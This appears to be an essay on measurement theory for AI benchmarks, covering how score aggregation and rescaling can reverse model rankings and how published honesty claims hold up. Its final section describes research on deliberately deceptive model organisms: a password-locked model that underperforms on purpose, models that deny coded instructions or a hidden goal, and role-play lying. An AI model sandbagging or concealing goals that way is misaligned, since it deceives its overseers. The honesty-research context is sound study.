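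Those are worst cases, and ordinary changes can have much smaller effects. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use software tools for financial tasks, ranks 13 models by the mean of nine metrics. Ranking them by the median instead gave a Kendall's tau of 0.974 with the published ranking, which means that one of the 78 pairs of models changed order. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. But a developer who wants a particular winner can search for a favorable scale, as Zhang and Hardt did.

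### Why one test ends up deciding

Suppose a rule calculates each model's composite from its own scores on two tests, and we want its rankings to stay the same when we rescale each test separately in a way that preserves the order of its scores. If model A beats model B on test 1 but loses on test 2, we can rescale the tests to turn these four scores into those of any other pair with the same pattern of results. The rule must therefore treat all such pairs alike. It can always favor the winner of test 1, always favor the winner of test 2, or always declare a tie.

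Declaring a tie whenever the two tests disagree leads to a contradiction. Suppose model C scores 75 on test 1 and 40 on test 2. C beats B on test 1 but loses to B on test 2, so B and C tie. A and B tie for the same reason. A and C should then tie too, but A beats C on both tests and ought to rank higher. The rule therefore has to follow one test whenever the two disagree.

Marichal and Mesiar give the result for any number of tests. If the composite changes continuously with the scores, and its comparisons stay the same when each test is rescaled separately, it must be a recoded version of one test's score or a constant. A rule that treats two or more tests alike therefore gives every model the same composite. A model's lowest score is an order statistic, and comparing models by it is meaningful when the tests share a scale, but not when each test can be rescaled separately. B's lowest score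 is 58 and A's is 50, but adding 30 to every score on test 2 raises B's lowest score to 70 and A's to 80, which reverses their order.

Looking at all the models together doesn't help, as the economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950. His impossibility theorem is about voters who rank candidates, and Zhang and Hardt apply it to benchmarks by treating tests as voters and models as candidates. The rules it covers use only each test's ranking, which is all that separate monotone rescaling preserves. Arrow's conditions are, in plain words:

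- The rule works for any combination of rankings that the tests might produce.
- It puts all the models in one order, without circles.
- If every test puts A above B, so does the composite.
- The order of A and B in the composite depends only on how each test orders those two, whatever other models are included.
- No single test always decides.

With at least three models and two tests, no rule meets all five conditions. A rule that meets the first four must always follow one test's ranking, though other tests may break that test's ties.

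| Rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Mean of the scores | Using only each test's order |
| Mean of z-scores | Using only each test's order, and ignoring other models |
| Average rank or win rate | Ignoring other models |
| Majority of tests for each pair | One order without circles |
| Dominance only | Ranking every pair of models |
| One chosen test | A say for the other tests |

We can also drop the first condition, because real tests may never produce the combinations of rankings that cause trouble. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) studies several restrictions on which combinations can occur. One requires that the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric ranks them lower and lower as we move away from its top model in either direction. With an odd number of metrics, majority comparisons then never form a circle.

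They checked this on MMLU, a knowledge test with 57 subjects. When all the metrics were variants of accuracy, the restriction held on every subject in 411 of 415 combinations of models and metrics. When the metrics included speed or output length, it held on every subject in only 1,015 of 3,071. The accuracy metrics were computed from the same answers with slightly different matching rules, so their agreement is unsurprising. Honesty tests that use different prompts probably agree much less, as the conflicting rankings in *DecepEval* suggest.

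### Z-scores, average ranks and win rates

A model's z-score on a test is its score minus the average score of all the models, divided by the standard deviation of their scores. *ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that make predictions from tables of data, averages z-scores across data sets. Z-scores remove differences in unit and zero point, so they would suit interval scales, but the average and the standard deviation depend on which models are included.

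Average rank has the same weakness. In the next table, A still scores 80 and 50, and B still scores 70 and 58. C scores 75 and 40, and D scores 60 and 54.

| Models included | Average rank of A | Average rank of B | Mean z-score of A | Mean z-score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 1.5 | 2 | 0.66 | −0.02 |
| A, B and D | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.61 |
| A, B, C and D | 2 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

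A and B tie, but adding a third model puts one of them ahead, and which one depends on the model added. Adding C puts A ahead because C ranks between A and B on test 1, pushing B down to third. Adding D instead puts B ahead because D ranks between them on test 2, pushing A down to third. The lead changes without anyone retesting A or B, and neither C nor D comes first on either test.

If the set of models is fixed, average ranks stay the same when each test is rescaled without changing the order of its scores, but mean z-scores can change enough to reverse a comparison. Suppose the third model comes last on both tests, with scores of 60 and 20. A then has a higher mean z-score than B (0.84 versus 0.47). If we rescale test 2 so that 20 becomes 48, every rank stays the same, but B now has the higher mean z-score (0.69 versus 0.38).

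Some developers fix two reference scores for each test instead. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a formula that maps a lower reference to 0 and an upper reference to 1, so adding another model to the table doesn't change the other models' scores. But the developers replaced the upper reference as stronger models appeared, and they warn that aggregate scores are directly comparable only when they use the same references. Changing a reference can reverse the order of two models. If the references are 50 and 100 on test 1 and 40 and 70 on test 2, B leads A by 0.50 to 0.47. Raising the upper reference on test 2 to 90 puts A ahead by 0.40 to 0.38.

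A win rate is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged over the tests. It sounds different from an average rank but gives the same order when there are no ties. With n models, the one in place r on a test beats n − r of the n − 1 others, so its average win rate is

(n − average rank) / (n − 1).

Stanford's HELM project used win rates for its earlier leaderboards. Xu, Mai and Liang (2025) explain in *HELM Capabilities* that they switched to mean scores because win rates depend on which models are compared and because small changes in scores can invert ranks. The switch solved those problems but introduced another, because one of the five scores is a judge rating from 1 to 10, which they rescale to 0–1 and average with accuracy rates.

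Win rates have an advantage over the mean when developers might train on the tests. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tests a developer would have to train on to put a chosen model first. On a suite of 24 reasoning tasks, the median was 22 tasks with win rates and 13 with the mean. The calculation holds the competing models fixed, so it doesn't cover manipulation by adding models.

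That kind of change can move models a long way on a leaderboard. Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models on 11 leaderboards that use win rates and searched for weaker models to add. On over half of the leaderboards, they could move a top model by at least half the length of the top group's ranking. *Beyond Arrow* reports that when models were ranked on accuracy, speed and output length, adding a single model reversed the order of two others in 44 of the 57 MMLU subjects. In one subject, adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already there, dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth. Both studies looked for reversals, so their results don't show how much a typical new model changes a ranking.

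A developer who wants to use win rates can specify a panel of comparison models in advance and keep it fixed. The claim "A wins more of its comparisons with this panel than B does" is then meaningful, but a different panel might favor B.

### Reporting only dominance

The remaining repair is to rank model A above model B only if A scores at least as high on every test and higher on at least one. This ranking doesn't change if each test is rescaled separately, and it doesn't depend on other models. It also doesn't matter if two tests are nearly the same, whereas an average gives such tests extra weight. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, combined 148 benchmarks and then listed some of them several times. With equal weights, the copies moved models by 1.95 places in the ranking on average, although they contained no new information. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar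 descriptions cut this to 0.63 places.

The drawback of dominance is that it leaves many pairs unranked, including A and B in the example. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) recommends accepting such gaps when comparing optimization algorithms, rather than forcing them into a single order. Adding more tests leaves more pairs unranked. If each test ordered two models at random, two tests would give the same order half the time, and six would all do so once in 32. Five of the 36 pairs kept their order throughout *DecepEval*, while chance alone would give about one. These five show some real agreement, but dominance leaves the other 31 pairs unranked.

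### New judges and new test versions

A new judge or a new set of prompts also creates a separate scale. Suppose last year's model scored 72 on an honesty test, and this year's model scores 65 on a harder version. The two scores don't show which model is more honest. If the developer runs last year's model on the harder version and it scores 58, this year's model is ahead on that version, and stays ahead under any order-preserving rescaling. When only the judge has changed, the new judge can rate saved transcripts without anyone running the old model again.

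Rerunning several old models on the new version of a test can also help rank a model that is no longer available. Suppose two old models scored 60 and 72 on the old version and 45 and 58 on the new one. If both versions put models in the same order, a retired model that scored 66 on the old version would score between 45 and 58 on the new one. A new model that scores 65 on the new version therefore ranks above the retired model, but one that scores 50 could rank above or below it. If the order of the rerun models changes by more than chance can explain, the two versions rank models differently and this method fails.

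Reruns restore the order, but they don't show whether honesty is improving faster, because the gains between successive models cover separate parts of the scale, and an order alone doesn't show which of two such gains is larger.

Switching to a judge from another company could reorder the models even if the new judge were no stricter. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, analyzed GPT-4's judgments of other models' conversations with a statistical model that allows for judges' biases. They estimated that GPT-4 favored models from its own provider enough to multiply their odds of winning by about 1.5, though they give no margin of error. When they corrected for this and other biases, about one pair of models in ten changed order (a Kendall's tau of 0.80 between the corrected and uncorrected rankings).

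For example, two sets of MASK honesty scores rank Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in opposite orders. Ren and colleagues gave Llama 72.0 and Claude 66.6. Scale Labs' leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, gives Llama 61.4 and the October 2024 release of Claude 72.3. The public and private examples came from the same process, but both gaps are too large to be explained by the choice of examples. Different releases or settings may have contributed to the reversal, so it can't be attributed to the prompts. Comparing Llama's 72.0 from Ren and colleagues with Claude's 72.3 from the leaderboard would make the models look almost tied.

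The same happens with knowledge tests. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, Xu, Mai and Liang found Gemini 1.5 Pro ahead of GPT-4o by 72.9% to 71.2%, while the test's own leaderboard put GPT-4o ahead by 74.7% to 70.3%. Changing only the wording of a prompt can also change the rankings. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared several wordings of a summarization prompt. More specific wordings raised scores across the board, and the rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.683 between wordings, so about one pair of models in six changed order. Most of these changes were among mid-range models with similar scores.

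Models with close scores are especially likely to change order when a benchmark's questions change. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) tested the effect of keeping only half of a benchmark's questions, chosen with the help of a check for questions that favor particular model families. On MMLU-Pro, models from different families that had been within one point of each other changed places in 47.1% of cases. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the figure was 30.9%. The overall rankings barely changed, with Kendall's taus of 0.924 and 0.948. A high correlation between two versions of an honesty test is therefore weak evidence that both would put two models a point apart in the same order.

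## Deciding how much rescaling to allow

The checks so far have counted every monotone rescaling equally, even one that makes one point near 80 worth fifty points elsewhere. Some statisticians reject this kind of test altogether. Some economists accept it but argue that extreme rescalings shouldn't count. If those economists are right, a developer who knows something about how a score relates to honesty can keep some comparisons that an order alone wouldn't support.

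### Objections to the invariance test

In 1953 the psychometrician Frederic Lord published a short story, *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*. In it, a university machine hands out shirt numbers, and the first-year players complain that theirs are too low. Despite the objection that shirt numbers only identify players, a statistician averages them and shows that chance is unlikely to explain the low numbers. Lord used the story to argue that statistical calculations work the same way wherever the numbers come from.

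The average in the story is good evidence about the machine but no evidence about the players. Similarly, a difference between two models' average judge ratings can show that the judge tends to rate them differently. Concluding that one model is more honest on average requires a further assumption.

*Measured Inference* bases a middle position on this distinction. In its example, a chief executive asks 50 employees to rate their satisfaction with the company's sexual harassment policies from 1 to 7. The men average 3.2 and the women 2.1, and a t-test finds the difference significant. She can conclude without any measurement theory that the two sets of answers come from different distributions. But she probably wants to know about attitudes or who is likely to leave, and the t-test alone doesn't settle that.

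A claim about scores carries over to the trait if the claim about the trait is meaningful and the scores are one of the trait's permissible scales. So even if honesty had an interval scale, "twice as large a gain" in lie rates would meet these conditions only if the lie rate were a straight-line function of honesty. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, finishing places in a race don't measure time, but if every runner on one team beats every runner on another, the first team's average time is faster. *Measured Inference* notes that many strong arguments are not deductively valid, which leaves room for evidence that a scale is roughly linear.

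Adams and colleagues restrict the statements people make from scores, not the calculations they run. On their view, a developer may average judge ratings to check whether a judge has become stricter, but the same average may not support a claim about honesty.

Paul Velleman and Leland Wilkinson argued in 1993 that data don't have a fixed scale type, because the type depends on the question someone asks. A lie rate is an example, since it can be read as a frequency or as a sign of the trait. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, agrees that the question determines which invariances a claim needs, but thinks that letting it define the scale type causes needless complications. Keeping the question separate from the scale type also prevents the mistake of thinking that asking how many times as honest one model is as another supplies the evidence a ratio would need.

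Hand traces much of the wider dispute to a difference in aims. Some researchers want numbers that mirror relations among the things they study, while others want numbers that predict well. He points out that prediction doesn't require understanding, just as someone can drive a car well without knowing how it works. If a developer uses honesty scores only to predict how many complaints a model will attract, any transformation that improves the predictions is acceptable. The developer can check the predictions against the complaints, but accurate predictions wouldn't show that equal differences in score represent equal differences in honesty.

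According to a more radical objection, the test rules nothing out, because anyone can make an unambiguous statement invariant by naming the scale it depends on. The claim that today's maximum temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's in Fahrenheit can become

(today − z) / (yesterday − z) = 1.10,

where z is the temperature at which a Fahrenheit thermometer reads zero. In Celsius, z is −17.8, and the maxima of 43.3 and 37.8 degrees still give a ratio of 1.10. A developer can do the same by saying "in MASK points".

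This is correct, but the rewritten claim doesn't explain why anyone should care about Fahrenheit's zero, or about MASK points. The test also still shows what follows from given facts. If we know only how models rank, we can't derive a claim that could be made false by rescaling the scores in a way that keeps their order. We would need to know more about the scale.

### The dispute over happiness surveys

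Economists have argued over this problem at length because much happiness research relies on ratings. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) examined when answers such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy" show which of two groups is happier on average. They concluded that the necessary conditions are unlikely ever to hold.

Bond and Lang's conditions are stricter than the dominance check for judge ratings because they allow people who give the same answer to differ in happiness, whereas the check treats two transcripts with the same rating as equally honest. With three possible answers, group A is certain to be happier on average than group B only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share of A giving the highest is at least the share of B giving the middle one. In an appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) tested nine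 prominent findings, and none met the conditions.

They then assumed that happiness can be put on a scale that makes it normally distributed within each group. If the groups have means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, an exponential rescaling brings the two means level at

c = 2(μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₂² − σ₁²),

and a larger c of the same sign reverses them. For positive c, the rescaling replaces each value h with exp(ch), which stretches the top of the scale. For negative c, it replaces h with −exp(ch), which stretches the bottom. Only when the standard deviations are exactly equal is there no such c.

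A fairly gentle bend in the scale is enough to cancel model F's lead over model D in the judge-rating example. F's transcripts had a mean position of 4.3 and a standard deviation of 2.0, while D's had a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula gives c = 0.6/(−3.75) = −0.16. This rescaling is only 1.6 times as steep at the judge's lowest threshold, 1.5, as at the highest, 4.5, though it continues to steepen below 1.5, where about 8% of F's transcripts lie.

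Here are three of Bond and Lang's results.

| Finding | On the normal scale | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Average happiness in the US as national income grew | Falls | Starts to rise beyond c = −0.68 |
| Harm from a point of unemployment, relative to a point of inflation | 1.73 times | 1.00 times at c = 0.375, 2.06 times at c = −0.375 |
| Nigeria's rank among 59 countries | 5th | 1st at c = 1.72, 59th at c = −1.72 |

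At c = ±1.72, happiness in the average country would be about as skewed as wealth in the United States, so the two country rankings, whose rank correlation is only 0.19, come from strong rescalings. A much milder rescaling makes unemployment and inflation equally harmful. In every case they could test, Bond and Lang also rejected the assumption that different groups turn their feelings into answers in the same way. If a judge rated two models by different standards, no single rescaling would apply to both.

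Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, replied that the possibility of a reversal matters less than how strange a scale it requires. They reanalyzed the first finding in the table, a version of the Easterlin paradox, by changing only the numbers given to the three answers. As national income grew, the shares of "very happy" and "not too happy" people both fell. If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the numbers for the three answers from lowest to highest, the change in average happiness is

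(h₃ − h₂) × change in share "very happy" − (h₂ − h₁) × change in share "not too happy".

For each one-unit increase in the logarithm of income per person, the first share fell by 5.4 percentage points and the second by 2.5. The effects of these declines on the average cancel when the lower gap, h₂ − h₁, is 2.11 times the upper gap. If the ratio is larger, the average rises with income.

But no choice of numbers made that rise statistically significant. In the most favorable case, where the top two answers count as equal, the p-value would be 0.13. The original fall wasn't significant either. Bond and Lang did find significant reversals, mainly because they let happiness vary with income among people giving the same answer. Kaiser and Vendrik consider such reversals speculative when changing the numbers alone can't produce them. In a large German panel survey, they found reversals impossible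 or implausible for almost all the standard demographic variables they examined.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, extended this approach to most of the wellbeing research in leading economics journals over fifteen years. They reproduced 73 papers with more than 28,000 estimated effects. For each rescaling, they calculated a cost from the gaps between adjacent answers:

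C = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (largest possible standard deviation).

A rescaling's departure from equal gaps ranges from 0, when all the gaps are equal, to 1, when a single gap covers the whole range. The rescaling that cancels the Easterlin result, with gaps in the ratio 2.11 to 1, has a departure of 0.36.

They also ran experiments on how people use response scales and found only small departures from equal spacing. About 25% of the published results changed sign under some rescaling that departed from equal spacing by a plausible amount, compared with about 60% when any monotone rescaling was allowed. Precisely estimated effects were much harder to reverse. Of the results originally significant at the 0.1% level, about 95% stayed significant at the 5% level under any monotone rescaling.

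The signs of the effects of unemployment and income were fairly robust, but their ratio, the amount of income that would compensate for unemployment, varied substantially even under plausible rescalings. This suggests that limiting the rescalings of honesty scores will do more to support "A improved more than B" than "A improved twice as much as B". The numerical limits don't apply to honesty scores, though, because how people use survey answers isn't evidence about how a language-model judge spaces its ratings or how a lie rate relates to honesty.

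### A limit on steepness

Kaiser and Vendrik's figure of 2.11 compares the sizes of two gaps. We can set a similar limit for any honesty score by requiring that the steepest part of a rescaling f be at most k times as steep as the least steep part. If a point on the old scale is worth m new points where f is least steep, it is worth at most km new points anywhere.

Suppose gain 1 covers g₁ points, gain 2 covers g₂, and the slope of the rescaling stays between m and km, where m is positive. After rescaling, gain 1 is at least m·g₁ and gain 2 is at most km·g₂. So if g₁ is more than k times g₂, gain 1 is still larger. At k = 1, only straight lines are allowed, as on an interval scale. With no limit on k, the scores give only an order.

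This gives "twice as much" a modest but defensible meaning, since a gain with twice as many points as another remains larger under every rescaling with k below 2. Squaring the scores made the gain from 70 to 80 larger than the gain from 20 to 40 because it made each point between 70 and 80 worth, on average, 2.5 times as much as a point between 20 and 40.

The ratio of the gains can still vary between g₁/(k·g₂) and k·g₁/g₂. At k = 1.5, a gain that is twice as large in points could be 1.33 to 3 times as large on the new scale.

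When two gains overlap, the shared stretch adds the same amount to both, so only the rest of each gain determines which is larger. A gain from 40 to 70 is 1.5 times as large as a gain from 60 to 80, but they share the stretch from 60 to 70. Without it, the first gain has 20 points left and the second has 10, so the first stays larger for any k below 2.

The same method works for averages of equally many scores. We pair the sorted scores, as in the dominance check, and add up each group's leads. If group X's leads total L₁ points and group Y's total L₂, X keeps the higher mean whenever k is below L₁/L₂. Once k exceeds L₁/L₂, a rescaling can reverse the means by being k times as steep on the stretches of the scale where Y leads as everywhere else. This is possible because those stretches never overlap the ones where X leads.

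The table applies this to comparisons from earlier sections. The last column gives the break-even k, below which the order can't change.

| Comparison | Points for the leader | Points against | Break-even k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from 20 to 40 over gain from 70 to 80 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Family X (50, 96) over family Y (70, 72) | 24 | 20 | 1.2 |
| Honesty prompt's gain on Llama-2-7B over its gain on Llama-2-13B | 6.6 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
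| Steering gain of the misaligned model over StTP's gain on Llama 3.3 70B | 7.4 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Three GPT models over three DeepSeek models | 9.3 | 0.6 | 15.5 |

An order alone supports none of these five claims. However, the claim about family X would fail on a slightly curved scale, while the claim about GPT models would fail only on a very sharply curved one. Sampling error also makes some of the figures imprecise. If each score came from 1,000 separately drawn examples, the 1.8 points in the fourth row are about one standard error, so the true break-even k could be much higher or lower than 4.1.

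We can judge whether a break-even k is high enough by comparing it with the k of rescalings that researchers already use, such as log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)). The steepness of log-odds is 1/(x(1 − x)), which is 4 at 50% and 11.1 at 90%, so its k between those scores is the ratio of the two, 2.8. A k that large can reverse a comparison in which one gain is twice the other. For example, the gain from 50% to 60% is twice the gain from 85% to 90% in percentage points, but smaller in log-odds.

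| Rescaling | k from 40% to 60% | k from 20% to 80% | k from 50% to 90% | k from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square of the score | 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Probit | 1.03 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 15 |
| Log-odds | 1.04 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 25 |
| Log of the lie rate, sign reversed | 1.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 50 |

Percentage points and log-odds are almost interchangeable near the middle of the range but very different near 100%, so the choice of scale is likely to matter to a developer comparing two models that seldom lie. A large k makes a reversal possible but doesn't guarantee one. For example, probit has a k of 2.3 between 50% and 90%, but the 50-to-60 gain is still slightly larger on that scale.

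A single value of k would be hard to defend for every honesty score. A developer can instead report the break-even value and let readers decide whether the scale could be that uneven. Anyone who does set a limit should do so before seeing the results and make it large enough to cover every scale they consider reasonable. For example, someone who considers both percentage points and log-odds reasonable for scores between 50% and 90% needs a k larger than 2.

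It may also help to know whether points are worth more near the top of the scale or lower down. The claim that the honesty prompt helped Llama-2-7B more would fail only if points around 77 were worth more than twice as much as points around 87. Log-odds, probit and the logarithm of the lie rate all make points around 87 worth more. If a developer had evidence that points near the top are worth at least as much as those below, the claim would hold without any limit on k.

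Kaiser and Lepinteur's cost is less suitable for this purpose because it describes the scale as a whole. On a judge's scale from 1 to 10, a cost of only 0.1 allows one gap to be twice as large as each of the other eight. If one model's gain falls in that gap, a twofold difference between gains could disappear.

### What a latent-variable model adds

Item response theory is one example of a latent-variable model, which explains observed scores by a quantity nobody observes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same idea to whole benchmarks, and the research organization Epoch AI uses their method for its Capabilities Index. They assume that

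score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α_b is 1, a model one unit more capable scores 73%, and one two units more capable scores 88%. For honesty tests, C could stand for the model's honesty, D for how much pressure the prompts put on the model to lie, and the score for the share of prompts on which it doesn't lie.

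The method can compare models that took different tests, as long as the tests share enough models. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its predictions can also fail. If a model does much better on one test than its single capability number predicts, that number doesn't fully describe the model's capabilities. Ho and colleagues found this for Claude models, which did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

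Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. So does dividing them all by a positive number and multiplying the slopes by the same number. Ho and colleagues fix the zero and the unit by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. We would expect an interval scale to have an arbitrary zero and unit, and Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, says that item response theory puts ability on an interval scale.

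That conclusion depends on keeping the formula as a difference. Let θ be a model's ability and D a test's difficulty, and replace them with A = e^θ and B = e^D. Then θ − D = ln(A/B), and the predicted score becomes

σ(α ln(A/B)) = A^α / (A^α + B^α).

Both versions make the same predictions, so no score can be evidence for one over the other. But equal differences in θ become equal ratios in A. Three models evenly spaced at θ = 0, 1 and 2 have A = 1, 2.72 and 7.39, where the second gap is 2.7 times the first.

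The choice affects a claim by Ho and colleagues. In one fit, they estimate that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was a little less than twice the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The table shows their estimates and two rescaled versions, which predict the same benchmark scores if we change the difficulties and the formula to match.

| Scale | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | First jump | Second jump | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
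| θ | 1.01 | 1.62 | 2.61 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 1.6 |
| e^θ | 2.75 | 5.05 | 13.60 | 2.31 | 8.55 | 3.7 |
| −e^(−θ) | −0.364 | −0.198 | −0.074 | 0.166 | 0.124 | 0.75 |

On the last scale, the first jump is the larger one. Ho and colleagues themselves use an exponential scale when they convert capability, C, into the length of task a model can complete, with the formula exp(3.69C − 4.58). By that formula, the second jump was about 40 times the first.

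The data may not even determine the shape of the curve. When Ho and colleagues replaced σ with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the new model predicted held-out scores about as well.

The logistic model gives "equal gains" a definite meaning in terms of frequencies, because raising θ by one unit multiplies an AI's odds of success on any one test by the same factor, wherever it starts. "Fine-tune X raised θ by twice as much as fine-tune Y" then means that if Y doubled an AI's odds of not lying on some test, X would quadruple them. A developer can check that on new prompts, and it may be what users care about, but it doesn't show that X changed the trait twice as much.

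Judge ratings need a model with more parts, because judges differ in strictness and prompts in difficulty. Katoch and colleagues recommend the many-facet Rasch model. In this model, the log-odds that a transcript receives rating j rather than j − 1 are

θ − δ − s − τ_j,

where θ is the ability of the model that produced the transcript, δ is the difficulty of the prompt, s is the judge's severity and τ_j is a threshold for rating j. If one judge is 0.7 units more severe than another, the odds of each higher rating are about half as large. With enough overlap between judges, the model can correct for this, so that a strict judge doesn't make a model look dishonest.

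The thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced, so the developer needn't assume that a step from 3 to 4 equals a step from 8 to 9. However, the basic formula assumes that each judge is equally severe with every model, so it needs an extra term for judges that favor their own provider's models. Katoch and colleagues warn that correcting known biases doesn't show that θ tracks the property of interest. Because the formula uses only sums and differences, exponentials of all its parts would fit the ratings equally well if they were multiplied and divided instead.

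### Evidence for equal steps

To argue for an interval scale, a developer needs observations that go beyond the order of the models. Additive conjoint measurement looks for them in how two factors combine. Krantz and colleagues set out the theory in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). Here the factors could be the model and the pressure that a set of prompts puts on it. The observations are the order of the honesty scores for all combinations, and the question is whether we can represent that order as a sum:

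φ(model) + ψ(prompt set).

We can use changes in pressure to compare the steps between A, B and C. Suppose that reducing the pressure from high to medium raises A's score to what B scored under high pressure, and raises B's score to what C scored under high pressure. The steps from A to B and from B to C are then equal, because each offsets the same change in pressure. Monotone rescaling of the scores can't alter this, since it keeps equal scores equal.

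A sum can represent the order only if the observations meet certain cancellation conditions. The simplest, called independence or single cancellation, requires models to keep the same order on every prompt set and prompt sets to keep the same order for every model. Double cancellation is more demanding. For any models a, b and c and any prompt sets x, y and z, it requires that

if a on y scores at least as high as b on x, and b on z scores at least as high as c on y, then a on z scores at least as high as c on x.

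This is because when we write the two premises as sums and add them, the terms for b and y cancel, which leaves the conclusion. These invented scores meet the first condition but violate the second.

| | High pressure (x) | Medium pressure (y) | Low pressure (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 45 | 55 |
| Model B | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Model C | 65 | 75 | 90 |

C always beats B, B always beats A, and every model scores higher under less pressure. A under medium pressure beats B under high pressure, 45 to 40, so reducing pressure from high to medium more than makes up for the difference between A and B. B under low pressure beats C under medium pressure, 80 to 75, so reducing pressure from medium to low more than makes up for the difference between B and C. If each score were the sum of a model effect and a pressure effect, the two reductions together would more than make up for the difference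 between A and C, and A under low pressure would beat C under high pressure. But A loses that comparison, 55 to 65, so no rescaling of the scores that preserves their order can turn them into such sums.

Fitting a logistic model doesn't test these conditions, because the procedure returns the best-fitting values of θ whether or not the conditions hold. A test must also allow for sampling error, since a small violation may be due to chance. With only a few models and prompt sets, data that pass the test are usually still compatible with a range of spacings. The theory determines the spacing up to a choice of unit and zero only when the factors also vary finely enough for changes in one to offset changes in the other.

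Even then, adding φ and ψ is a convention. If φ + ψ represents the order, so does e^φ × e^ψ, where equal steps are equal ratios instead of equal differences. The observations still support the claim that one fine-tune offsets twice as many equal steps of pressure as another, but calling this "twice as much honesty" depends on choosing the additive version. The developer must also show that φ reflects honesty and not, for example, a tendency to refuse under pressure.

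*DecepEval* reports results that conflict with the simplest of these conditions, though it was not designed to test them. DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 swapped order between tool use and coding, so one additive scale can't cover both kinds of task. Restricting the scale to one kind may not be enough, since Grok 4.5 fell to last place on long projects when the tasks added an incentive to deceive. A developer who wants to measure honesty in equal steps would first have to find prompts on which models keep their order as the pressure changes.

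## Checking published honesty claims

Published claims rarely make clear whether a number describes how often a model lied on one test or how honest the model is in general. To check a claim, we first decide which meaning fits its wording. We then look for the scores and counts behind it and ask whether an admissible rescaling could make the claim false. Most of the examples below are about Claude models because Anthropic, their developer, reports several honesty tests in each system card, the document it publishes with a new model.

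### An average over five settings

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tests ways to make Claude models more honest in five settings where they lie. Training on honest answers to prompts that encourage deception raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that encourages honesty raised it to 65%.

Fine-tuning alone multiplied the honesty rate by 1.9 and cut the dishonesty rate by a third, from 73% to 48%. Adding the prompt brought the honesty rate to 2.4 times its original level and the dishonesty rate down to 35%, about half its original level. Saying that "fine-tuning made the models 2.4 times as honest" would therefore credit fine-tuning with the prompt's share of the improvement.

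Even with the right numbers, "2.4 times as honest" treats the average as a ratio scale of the trait. The average also combines very different tests:

- In MASK, Claude Sonnet 3.7 plays a role that gives it a reason to lie.
- In Harm Pressure, the same model answers two-option questions from users who seem to want to cause harm.
- In Password Lock, a version of the model does worse at mathematics unless the prompt contains a password.
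- In Secret Side Constraint, another version follows coded instructions but denies knowing about them.
- In the auditing game, a version of the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 pursues a hidden goal and denies it.

A Claude judge labels the answers in three of the five settings. In the other two, a model counts as honest on a question if its accuracy is at most 20 percentage points below a baseline, which is its accuracy without the harmful context in Harm Pressure and with the password in Password Lock. The five rates therefore have separate scales, and the order of two averages is reliable only if one model or method does at least as well as the other in every setting. Wang and colleagues describe improvement in all five settings when fine-tuning and the prompt are combined, so the claim "the combination improved honesty" probably meets this condition.

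The ratio also depends on how one setting, Harm Pressure, was built. It includes only questions that Sonnet 3.7 answered correctly when asked neutrally and wrongly when the user seemed malicious, so the model's starting rate there is 0% by construction. The other four settings must average about 34% at the start. The combination scored around 80% on Harm Pressure, which leaves an average of about 61% for the other four. Dropping Harm Pressure therefore lowers the ratio from 2.4 to 1.8.

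A score that starts at zero can only rise, so even an intervention that scrambled the model's answers would look helpful. Wang and colleagues checked for a related problem by fine-tuning on unrelated data, such as code and web text. Honesty fine-tuning had a clearly larger effect, which is good evidence that the content of the honesty data mattered.

Rankings of the techniques by average score are less reliable. Fuzzing, which adds random noise to a model's activations, generally didn't help, but it worked extremely well in Password Lock. If it beat fine-tuning there, stretching that setting's scale far enough would put fuzzing ahead on average. Comparisons within one setting avoid this problem. In the auditing game, fine-tuning reached 36% and prompting 10%, so fine-tuning stays ahead under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores.

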